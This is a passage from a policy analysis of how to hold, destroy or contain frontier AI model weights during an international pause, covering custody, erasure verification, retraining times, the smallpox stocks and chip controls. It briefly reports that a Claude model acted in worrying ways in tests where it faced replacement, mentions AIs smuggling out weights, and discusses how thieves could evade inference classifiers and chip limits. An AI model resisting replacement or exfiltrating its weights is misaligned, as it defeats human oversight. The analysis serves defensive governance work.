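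Commercial software escrow has the opposite purpose to international custody of weights, because it is meant to preserve access. A software supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The supplier keeps its own copy and carries on working, so the agent doesn't need to check that the supplier kept nothing. Escrow agents do have useful experience in testing that deposits are complete and in writing precise conditions for release.

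### Who controls the custodian?

A vault containing several countries' best models would be a very attractive target. Storing the models together is still reasonable if the vault is much safer than the sites it replaces, because the theft of one frontier model could damage a pause almost as much as the theft of ten. But if attackers get in, every country that deposited a model loses it at once. Separate vaults, each holding only one share of each model, would reduce this danger. A data centre that runs the models cannot spread them out in the same way.

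The host state could also seize the site. International status, foreign guards and a treaty may deter it, but they cannot stop an army. Soldiers who capture an encrypted file would still need the keys, which are held abroad. A running data centre, however, has readable weights in its memory, so staff would need to be able to wipe that memory quickly. Harack and colleagues suggest using several sites in different countries so that no single host can demand concessions by threatening a shutdown.

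A custodian's strongest member can take control of it without military force by supplying most of its money, chips or staff. If only the United States and China controlled the arrangement, other countries would depend on both. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* makes a similar point about a company that puts a model in a secure enclave and shares control with one other organisation. The technology lets the two share control, but a vote between them does not represent everyone else.

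Any member with a veto could block the use of a model to gain leverage on unrelated issues. For example, the member might block a medical research project until it got a concession on trade. During a long halt, this leverage could last for years. The treaty could limit it by specifying in advance which uses qualify and letting technical staff approve them.

The IAEA's fuel bank is a rough precedent for international custody. It stores up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal reactor fuel supply breaks down. A country must meet published conditions, including having safeguards in force, and the agency's director general applies them without a new political negotiation. The bank shows that states can agree on a neutral host and rules for release, but the first uranium arrived in 2019, nine years after the IAEA's board approved the bank. The stakes were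 also fairly low, since reactor fuel is normally for sale and no country had to give up its own.

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The Baruch Plan drew on a report that year by Chester Barnard, Robert Oppenheimer and others. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends that report as a guide for an international AI project. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violators. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December 1946. The plan stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

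Rivals could avoid part of that dispute by depositing their weights on the same day, but the leading country's advantage would be harder to remove. Its engineers would still know how to build the model, and if it kept its chips, it could train a replacement after leaving the agreement. The country that was behind would therefore probably want chip limits to take effect at the same time as the deposits.

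### Who would choose custody over destruction?

Developers and their investors would clearly prefer custody to destruction, because they have spent heavily on these models and would want to sell them again if the pause ended. A government might want a strong model in reserve to defend against an attack by someone who had kept a leaked copy. A country that was behind might also prefer custody if it came with guaranteed access, because destroying the leader's model would not give that country the leader's knowledge.

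Safety researchers have a different reason to want weights held in custody. If a model has deceived its testers or broken into other companies' computers, its weights are evidence of how that happened. A joint data centre could let researchers study the weights without giving anyone a copy.

Some people also oppose deletion for the model's own sake. *Proof of retention* treats current models as early attempts at creating minds and argues for keeping them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. A treaty requiring destruction would conflict with that promise, but sealed storage might not. *Proof of retention* recommends that developers keep their own files and prove that they still have them, rather than use escrow, which creates another copy. This would preserve the weights, but during a pause it would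 leave them with the party that has the most reason to use them.

Governments that consider a model too dangerous to release under any foreseeable conditions have little reason to guard it for decades. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, argues for destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, to slow any violator. It also proposes that the permitted level of capability change with circumstances. Custody suits a changing limit better than destruction does, because if members later raised the limit, they could return a sealed model but would have to retrain a destroyed one.

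## What would destroying weights require, and would it last?

Engineers can erase a file for good, but nobody can prove that it was the last copy. A developer that still knows how it trained a model can also train it again. Retraining a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about seven weeks on 100,000 H100s. Destroying weights therefore only delays the model's return, and the length of the delay depends mostly on who still has chips.

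### A breakout time of two to three years

The September 2026 essay that calls for destroying GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1 takes its method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The negotiators wanted Iran to stay at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so they set limits on uranium and centrifuges to match. Under the essay's plan, governments would first agree how long a violator should need to reach a gravely dangerous capability, then decide which models and how many chips people could keep.

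The essay's two main examples of grave danger are full recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. Its target is two to three years, which is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. Governments that aim for three years still have time to react if the true figure is one, but they may not if they aim for one year and the true figure is four months.

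The case for destroying existing models depends on AI helping to build its successors. Because each model speeds up work on the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. A model can therefore be harmless to run but too close to that capability to keep. A few companies hold the strongest closed weights, so destroying those weights would set everyone back, though only to the level of the best published model. The essay presents its choice of which models to destroy as an instinct rather than a calculation.

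Governments could also lengthen breakout time by limiting chips. In the essay's illustration, keeping GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as keeping the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The limits would change with events. If someone leaked a method that made training much more efficient, the authority running the pause might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it.

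Deleting weights would probably not be enough on its own to meet the target of two to three years. The essay puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the leaders, while Raschka put the gap at about three months in early December. In Gan's model, a follower that starts three months behind regains the frontier in about nine months. The remaining time would have to come from chip limits, or from however long frontier models would still take to become dangerous.

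### Finding every copy

A developer ordered to destroy a model would have to search several kinds of places.

- **Serving machines.** At eight H100s to a server, OpenAI's computing for inference at the end of 2025 would have filled about 100,000 servers, any of which might have a model on its local drives.
- **Checkpoints.** A snapshot for resuming training takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 34 terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3. A hundred such snapshots would fill a little over a hundred 30-terabyte drives.
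- **Backups.** Companies deliberately keep these in other buildings, and automatic systems may make them without anyone on the model's team knowing.
- **Modified versions.** A fully fine-tuned or compressed copy is a working model in its own right, but a low-rank adaptation is useless without the original.
- **Outside holders.** Cloud companies, government agencies and safety testers may have copies on systems that the developer cannot search.

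Even an honest search can easily miss a copy. If there are copies in 1,000 places and searchers have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, they will find them all only 37 percent of the time.

Negotiators would also have to define which other models count as versions of the one they want destroyed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has written such definitions. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the FTC's first order to delete algorithms to a 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. A 2021 settlement gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, ninety days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data.

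A treaty could use that wording to cover any model developed in whole or in part from the weights or outputs of a banned one. If the treaty left out outputs, a developer could distil the banned model into a new one before the deadline and keep the new one. But a rule that included outputs might also cover published Chinese models that American agencies believe were distilled from Claude and GPT, and nobody can recall published models. A workable rule would probably cover only unpublished models above a set level of capability.

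### Erasing the drives and certifying it

Ordinary deletion removes a file's index entry but leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives complicate overwriting because they keep moving data between memory cells to spread the wear, and old data can survive in cells that ordinary software cannot reach. Engineers can do better by using the drive's built-in erase command, destroying the key if the data was encrypted, or grinding the drive into small pieces.

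Destroying an encryption key takes seconds, but it makes the weights unrecoverable only if every copy was encrypted from the start, nobody kept the key, and the encryption holds. Given the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026, a treaty partner could reasonably insist on grinding up the drives too. The expensive AI chips would not need to be destroyed, because their working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

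For a treaty, inspectors would first hash the file to check that it was the declared model, then watch the destruction and sign a certificate. A company's own certificate can be much weaker, as the FTC's cases show. According to the FTC, Everalbum promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The agency then ordered the same company to delete the photos and the models.

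A more recent case involved Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that received about three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company has deleted the photos and the models trained on them. But PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and separately told a congresswoman's office nine days later that it had deleted any models trained on them. Neither assurance involved an outsider watching the deletion.

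The FTC may also be losing interest in these orders. Law360 quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador calling the deletion of data and algorithms "more extreme measures", though he added that every option remained available.

### What can a machine prove about its own memory?

A proof of secure erasure can check that a device's memory has been erased without destroying the hardware. A verifier tells the device to fill its memory with new data and then checks that the data are there. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a simple version in which the verifier sends a random sequence and the device sends it back. If the sequence is as large as the device's writable memory, there is no room for anything else, because random data cannot be compressed. A device that kept 100 bits of its old contents would have to guess 100 bits of the new data, with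 about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of guessing correctly.

Over a ten-gigabit link, filling a two-terabyte drive this way would take about 27 minutes, and reading it back another 27. Some protocols avoid most of that traffic by having the device calculate the new data itself, using a procedure that needs the whole memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares two protocols with different drawbacks. One erases all of the memory and has a formal proof of security, but it needs more computation than the other, which erases only a small fraction.

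A device can pass the test and keep its old contents if a second machine stores the random data and answers for it. Designers have therefore usually assumed that the device is cut off from any network during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three protocols that require only that the device's connection to any such helper be relatively slow. In a data centre with fast cables, inspectors would probably still want to unplug the cables.

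The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has. A server that reported 8 terabytes but contained 10 could pass the test while keeping Kimi K3's weights in the unreported 2. Solid-state drives normally include spare capacity that they do not report, so inspectors would need to open a sample of machines and examine the parts.

A successful proof shows that one device no longer has the weights. It provides no information about a drive that someone took out of the building last year. Such proofs would still be useful for checking tens of thousands of ordinary servers, which could then go back to permitted work.

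### How soon could someone rebuild the model?

A developer that destroys a model still has the training data, the code and the people who built it. A treaty could require the developer to destroy the data and code too, but a violator could hide those files as easily as weights, and the staff would still remember how to build the model. Acquiring that knowledge was the expensive part, because most of a developer's research computing is spent finding out what works, and a team repeating the training run would not need to redo that research.

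An H100 running at a quarter of its rated 16-bit speed would need about 112 million hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of that size in 47 days, plus the time for post-training. A state limited to 10,000 hidden H100s, about the smallest site that MIRI expects intelligence services to find, would need 15 months. For the run to take two years, the agreement would have to limit a violator to about 6,400 H100s. If either state had a surviving copy of the weights, it could start using it the same day.

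These times shrink as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the number of years until a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP can be remade within the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ is

log(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / log 3 ≈ 4.2.

After 4.2 years, then, a developer could lawfully train a model as capable as the one it had destroyed, and a cheat could do so sooner. The table includes a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could complete in about seven weeks.

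| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a lawful 10²⁴ FLOP run is enough | Years until a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ninefold | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Twofold | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 5.7 |

A ban on research into better algorithms would slow the fall. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the effect of destroying the weights would last more than two and a half times as long. But developers could still use methods they had discovered before the ban and not yet tried on a large run, so the first year or two might be worse than the table implies. Chips would also keep improving unless the agreement stopped that too.

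Members could lower the limit instead, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows them to change its thresholds once it is in force. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, they would have to divide the limit by three every year. After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which the draft starts to require permission for a run, and it would prohibit a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

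### What happened to the smallpox stocks

Governments have debated for forty years whether to destroy the last samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed about 2 million people in 1967, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, 75 laboratories stored the virus in 1975. By 1984 only two did, in Moscow and Atlanta, because the others had destroyed their stocks or handed them over.

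The last two collections proved much harder to eliminate. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) recounts that WHO's member states endorsed destruction in 1996 and set a date of June 1999. When that date came, they postponed destruction so that scientists could finish work on tests, drugs and vaccines. They have never revoked the decision or carried it out. According to WHO, member states noted in 2024 that the research should continue. A WHO team inspected the Atlanta laboratory again in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

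The delay had benefits. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. Most of WHO's advisory committee thought that scientists still needed the live virus to develop more antiviral drugs, but no longer needed it for vaccine work, apart from studies already approved. A committee reviewing a dangerous AI model would probably hear similar requests for more time, some of them justified.

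In June 2014, staff at an American facility found 16 vials, decades old, that were labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, including a strain that scientists had not seen before. Officially, only two sites had held the virus for the previous thirty years. Nobody seems to have hidden the vials on purpose. They were forgotten, even though they were physical objects in a country with strong reason to look for them.

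WHO's procedure for destroying smallpox material is a good model for destroying weights. In 2014, South Africa destroyed its cloned fragments of smallpox DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. The 16 vials were later destroyed as well. Witnesses could watch the destruction of weights in much the same way but, as with smallpox, they could vouch only for what was in front of them.

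Meanwhile, scientists learned to make such viruses from scratch. A team reported to WHO's committee in 2016 that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. WHO now forbids attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and allows no laboratory outside the two repositories to hold more than 20 percent of the genome. But researchers have published the sequences of about 50 smallpox samples, and Moss and Smith warn that synthesis may undermine any decision to destroy the remaining stocks. By contrast, AI developers mostly keep their training data and code, the equivalent of the sequence, private.

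Experts drew opposite conclusions from the possibility that smallpox could be synthesized. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, saw a reason to keep the virus for research, since it might return anyway. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* favors destruction, because once the official stocks are gone, any new case must result from deliberate wrongdoing. The second argument carries over well to AI. Once every lawful copy of a model is gone, anyone caught running it has broken the agreement, and no government can blame theft from a licensed site.

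### The advantage to whoever keeps a copy

A state can gain more by cheating on an agreement to destroy weights than on most arms control measures. An extra hidden copy gives its owner no lead while other states have the same model, but once they destroy theirs, it becomes the best model in the world, and nobody else has an equally good one to defend against it. If ten holders each had an independent 5 percent chance of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 percent.

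A hidden duplicate could undo the destruction of weights, as the Iran nuclear deal illustrates. Under the deal, Iran removed the core of its Arak reactor and filled it with concrete. In January 2019, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the reactor's tubes. Using the tubes would have taken long and visible construction work, whereas a second set of weights would need only a server.

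A sealed copy in international custody would reduce the advantage of keeping a hidden copy, because the other members could retrieve the sealed one if a hidden copy appeared. But someone could still steal the sealed copy.

### Who would object, and who would pay?

Companies would lose products that earn them billions of dollars, and users would lose tools they rely on. In the United States, the government must normally pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have made exceptions for dangerous or threatened property. In 1941, the US Army demolished oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the government owed the owners nothing for them. A company would have a fair case that a peacetime order against a lawful product is different.

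The amount of compensation would also be hard to settle. In a race, a model loses much of its value within a year as better ones appear. A halt would prevent that loss, so the best existing model would be worth more just when the government ordered its destruction.

Destroying weights would also conflict with Anthropic's promise to preserve them. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers the models the company releases and those it uses significantly in-house. Anthropic gave four reasons: some users value particular models; researchers still have much to learn from old ones; in tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement; and, most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation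 commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the original pledge as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

A treaty would not necessarily force Anthropic to break its promise to preserve model weights. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. A national law carrying out a treaty would presumably qualify.

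In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström thinks the pledge was a mistake. He imagines a company discovering, months after release, that its model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. He accepts that research access and the possible welfare of models are serious reasons to keep weights. But he rejects the argument that a company should keep a model because it might misbehave if faced with deletion, since a company with that fear should not have deployed the model.

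His objection is a persuasive argument against an unconditional promise, but a weaker one for immediate deletion. Investigators would need to study the model to find out how every test had missed a dangerous ability. One of his readers suggests keeping it offline for researchers and deleting it on a fixed date. The welfare argument does not clearly rule this out either. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, calls Anthropic's pledge a good precedent but doubts that storing weights does much directly for the models.

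In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but acted in worrying ways when the testers left it no other option. Engineers carrying out a destruction order should therefore cut the model's access to the company's systems before they begin, and should not use copies of it to help find the weight files.

### Destroying only some models

Unreleased models are the easiest to destroy. They have no customers, relatively few copies and, if METR's evidence from Anthropic is typical, the largest lead over published models. Destroying them would cost little current revenue and leave no models more capable than those the public already uses. But outsiders may not know they exist, and a company could avoid the rule by releasing one just before the deadline. Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights would also cover any unreleased models that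 its own staff use heavily.

A second option is to switch models off without deleting them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would require large companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, considers the requirement obviously good but notes that a company might prefer to pay the maximum fine of about $20 million a day. The White House has already used export controls to make Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Switching a model off is easy to reverse if the danger turns out to be small. However, the weights could still be stolen, and a government that left the agreement could have the model running again within hours.

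Negotiators could also agree now to destroy a model later, once researchers have finished with it. The smallpox decision worked this way, but by default the stocks were kept until members agreed on a date. In 2011, WHO's member states reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but said they still needed a consensus on when, so any holder that wanted more time could get it. A treaty on weights could instead require destruction on an agreed day unless every party voted to keep them.

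## Could controls on chips stop escaped weights from being used?

Controls on chips can limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs, but they probably cannot stop the thief from running one. The limit is still useful because some of the worst dangers, such as secretly automated AI research, require thousands of copies working at once. To enforce it, governments would need to know where nearly all the world's AI chips are and have tools for restricting inference, most of which are still years from being ready.

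### How many chips does a stolen model need?

Kimi K3 is a good example because Moonshot has published its specifications. Its weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the model with roughly 740 gigabytes to spare. The chips use the spare memory to keep track of each conversation, so the amount of spare memory limits how many people the server can handle at once.

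Memory also limits speed. To add one token to every conversation, the chips have to read the record of each conversation and, when there are many, nearly all the weights. The eight chips can together read about 64,000 gigabytes per second. Suppose the server handles 256 conversations that take up 2.5 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, and reaches half its theoretical speed. Its output is then

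256 × ½ × 64,000 / (1,560 + 640) ≈ 3,700 tokens per second.

Each user gets about 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Research agents work with long documents and large programs, so the table allots each agent four times as much memory as a user.

| | 10,000 constant users | 10,000 research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for each | 2.5 GB | 10 GB |
| Number per server | 256 | 64 |
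| Tokens per second for each | 15 | 15 |
| Servers | 40 | 157 |
| B300 chips | 320 | 1,256 |
| Approximate H100-equivalents | 800 | 3,100 |

Capacity for ten thousand constant users could serve several hundred thousand customers, since most people use a chatbot for only a few minutes a day. A skilled operator could probably manage with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that its service produced 168 billion tokens a day on an average of about 227 servers with older chips, or roughly 8,600 tokens per second per server. Its model requires about a third as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, but spreading the model across many linked servers also increased DeepSeek's throughput a lot.

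The world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the service for 10,000 users would need about 0.004 percent of them. Finding it would mean locating roughly one office building's worth of equipment.

### One copy or thousands?

A thief who needs only one slow copy may not need AI chips. Kimi K3 uses only part of its weights for each token, so a computer running a single conversation reads about 58 gigabytes per token. A server with two ordinary processors and two terabytes of ordinary memory can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second. At half that speed, it would produce eight or nine tokens per second. Hobbyists ran the full DeepSeek R1 this way in early 2025 on a computer that cost about $6,000.

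Eight tokens per second is nearly 700,000 a day, more than anyone could read. That would be enough for someone who wanted a model's help to design a biological weapon, or for a rival developer studying how the model behaves. Hacking takes more computation, but not much. Breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's test network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. At $5 an hour per chip, that would rent a server with eight B300s for about four hours, so one server might be enough for several such break-ins a day.

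Other uses require many chips. A state that wanted 100,000 research agents would need about 1,560 servers, or about 31,000 H100-equivalents, just to run them, and more chips for their experiments. Those servers alone would be about three times the size of the smallest data centre that MIRI expects intelligence services to find. Defrauding millions of people at once, or replacing a large part of a country's office work, would also take many chips.

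Chip controls therefore protect a pause best against a rival that wants to build a successor model, and much less against terrorists or a small group of hackers. If a single copy of a model is already dangerous, governments cannot rely on chip controls to contain it.

### Tools for restricting inference

Most of these tools were designed to stop large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), combines many of them into a "Compute Pause Button" meant to prevent the training of dangerous models. It acknowledges that some of the tools, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. Scher and Thiergart made the table's time estimates in November 2024, assuming a serious development effort.

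| Tool | Use against escaped weights | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and inspecting chips | Shows who could run many copies | Possible now, if states allow inspectors in |
| Screening a data centre's inputs and outputs | Detects forbidden uses at known sites | 1–2 years |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Keep out known thieves and banned customers | Already in use |
| Licences built into chips | Let authorities cut off an operator | 1–3 years for added hardware, 2–5 for new chips |
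| Lists of approved models | Block every other model on covered chips | 2–6 years |
| Weights encrypted for particular chips | Make a copied file useless elsewhere | Depends on more secure chips |

All the other tools work better if governments know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide could supply more than 10 megawatts. Governments could also move scattered chips into fewer, larger sites, for instance by offering universities cheap computing there. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit, and a missing chip would be easier to notice.

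Inspectors at a known site still have to work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a classifier, a small model that reads all of the main model's inputs and outputs and reports only whether they are permitted. They expect it to add less than 10 percent to the cost of inference. It could miss most prohibited requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would involve many of them and inspectors would need to catch only one. But a state running a stolen model could route its requests around the classifier unless inspectors controlled every chip in the building. Baker and colleagues propose network taps and power sensors that could reveal this unexplained work, but the 320-chip service in the example would be too small for their system.

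Cloud companies can check who is renting their chips. A US rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. These checks establish a customer's identity but do not reveal which model the customer loads, so a thief could rent forty servers through a respectable-looking company without the order seeming unusual.

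A chip with a built-in licence would count its operations and stop after a set number until its owner entered a new code signed by the authorities. After a theft, the authorities could refuse to renew the licence of anyone suspected of running the stolen model. They would first need evidence, because the licence controls the chip and not the software on it. Existing chips would need a separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof case, and opening the case would destroy the chip. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of these powers, because whoever controls them could shut down another country's computing.

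An approved list is better suited to stopping stolen weights than a list of banned models. The secure processor would hash a model as it loaded and refuse to run it unless the hash was on the list. A thief could evade a ban by changing one weight, but the altered model still wouldn't be on the approved list. However, every company and researcher who adapted a model would need permission to run the new version. Regulators could exempt small models, but a thief might then try to split a large model into pieces that each looked small.

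Encrypting the weights for particular chips would avoid this burden on everyone else, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips can protect the keys well enough. More speculatively, they suggest running one layer of the model in a monitored data centre and the rest anywhere. A thief who stole the rest would still need the missing layer to generate each token. But a single layer is a small part of a model, so a thief with some chips could probably train a replacement.

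### The American rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to computing power that companies use remotely. Chinese companies that could not lawfully import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

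"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,840, so it would take about 758 H100s to reach the threshold. Newer chips score higher because they are very fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so about 220 B300s would reach it. Those chips would fill 28 servers, enough to run Kimi K3 for about 7,000 constant users.

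The rule applies to running models as well as training them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the agency wants to control computing power that foreign companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, including for cyber-espionage and weapons development. BIS will consider applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

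The rule also covers chips already abroad. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) had assured legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using chips they had already installed. Now, an operator that already provides significant computing power to the restricted companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a service among them.

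The rule has large gaps for stolen weights. It does not add up the computing power that a Chinese company rents from several unconnected providers, and inference is easy to divide this way because separate copies of a model do not need to communicate. It also does not cover a criminal group in a country that is not under an embargo. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running models abroad would suit a company with stolen weights, which would not need to train a model.

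The rule seems to be having an effect, since SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled because of it. But it also formally repealed the January 2025 controls, including the export classification for model weights that the government had never enforced. American export law now does more to control the chips that could run a stolen model, but no longer has a separate category for model weights.

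### Why limits on training leave inference free

Scher and Thiergart's most developed proposal for preventing large training runs would do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model. They would divide a data centre into pods of 128 H100s, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

The method relies on pods exchanging far more data in training than in inference. Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters. In training, a full set of updates to the weights is about 812 gigabytes, and each pod produces one every 6.2 seconds, so it must send 131 gigabytes per second. A pod doing inference only receives and sends text, which takes at most 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore requires each pod to send data about 1.5 million times faster.

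Engineers are finding ways to train with slower connections. Scher and Thiergart assume that compressing the updates and sending them less often could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They set the bandwidth limit a hundred times lower, at 125 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for inference. They chose this limit partly to keep lawful AI services running, but it would allow a stolen model to run just as well.

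The slow connections would at least make it hard to load a stolen model into a pod. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Kimi K3 would take 144 days. Lawful operators would face the same delay, so Scher and Thiergart suggest periodically switching on a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the same file would load in about half a minute. Inspectors could check what was being loaded while the fast connection was on, for example by comparing the file's hash with an approved list. But they could not tell from inspecting the cables alone whether the operator had loaded a lawful model or a stolen one.

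Smaller pods would also restrict inference. A pod of four H100s has 320 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would have to be spread over five pods, which would pass intermediate results to each other for every token. If each result contained 5,000 numbers at 16 bits, the slow connections would allow only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, though that may not be possible without making the answers worse. The model would be too slow for a large service but fast enough for one person.

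Pods this small would also cripple lawful services that run large models. Governments could allow bigger pods at approved sites, but a state that wanted to run a stolen model could use those sites. The MIRI draft keeps services like ChatGPT running to attract members. An agreement that does this therefore needs a way to tell one model from another, which bandwidth limits cannot provide.

### Every running copy has to be known

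To control how people use a model, inspectors need to know about every running copy and make sure each one has the required monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think the best way to know about every copy is to keep the weights in a few secure sites from training onward. They warn that strong security for weights "may be the only chance to monitor inference". The security would also have to work against the host country's government, which might want a secret copy. They estimate that this would take one to five years to achieve.

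Once a copy escapes, inspectors can account for every running copy only if they control nearly every chip that could run it. Scher and Thiergart think restrictions on chips could give governments some confidence that nobody is running an unapproved model, but probably not a strong guarantee. They consider preventing such use feasible but very difficult if the model needs more than about 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. By comparison, Kimi K3 needs only six B300 chips to hold its weights.

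While the weights are secure, inspectors can watch a handful of sites, and controls on other chips are an extra precaution. After an escape, those controls are the only safeguard left, and they are at their weakest because whoever has the weights needs very few chips to use them.

Chip controls would still be worth having. A thief limited to a few hidden servers could not match the research effort of a large developer, and a state would risk exposure if it tried to divert a whole data centre. In the extended version of Gan's model, a follower with stolen weights still needed years to get far beyond the frontier, and cutting its supply of chips would lengthen that time. But governments should treat chip controls as a way to gain time after a theft, not as a substitute for preventing one.

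### Will the limits last?

The number of chips needed to run a given model is likely to keep falling, mostly because of compression. Moonshot already publishes Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight, but Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that thieves could compress stolen weights to about 1 bit each, then repair some of the damage with further training. At 1 bit, Kimi K3 would take up 350 gigabytes and fit on two B300s, though probably with a noticeable loss of ability.

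Models are also becoming more efficient. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while the much more capable Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, so the arithmetic per token has fallen by about three quarters in two years. But Kimi K3 needs more memory because it has seven times as many parameters in total. A limit on memory may therefore stay effective longer than a limit on computing speed. A thief could get around both limits by using the stolen model to train a smaller one.

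Consumer hardware is already catching up with the largest models. In 2025, Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use. Four of them could run Kimi K3 at perhaps seven tokens per second for one user. No government could easily register every powerful desktop computer, and many people would object.

Large numbers of chips are already outside any future regime. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, that would power 1.25 million H100s. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through an enforcement gap. Both figures are uncertain, but even 1 percent of the lower one would be several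 times the 320 chips in the example.

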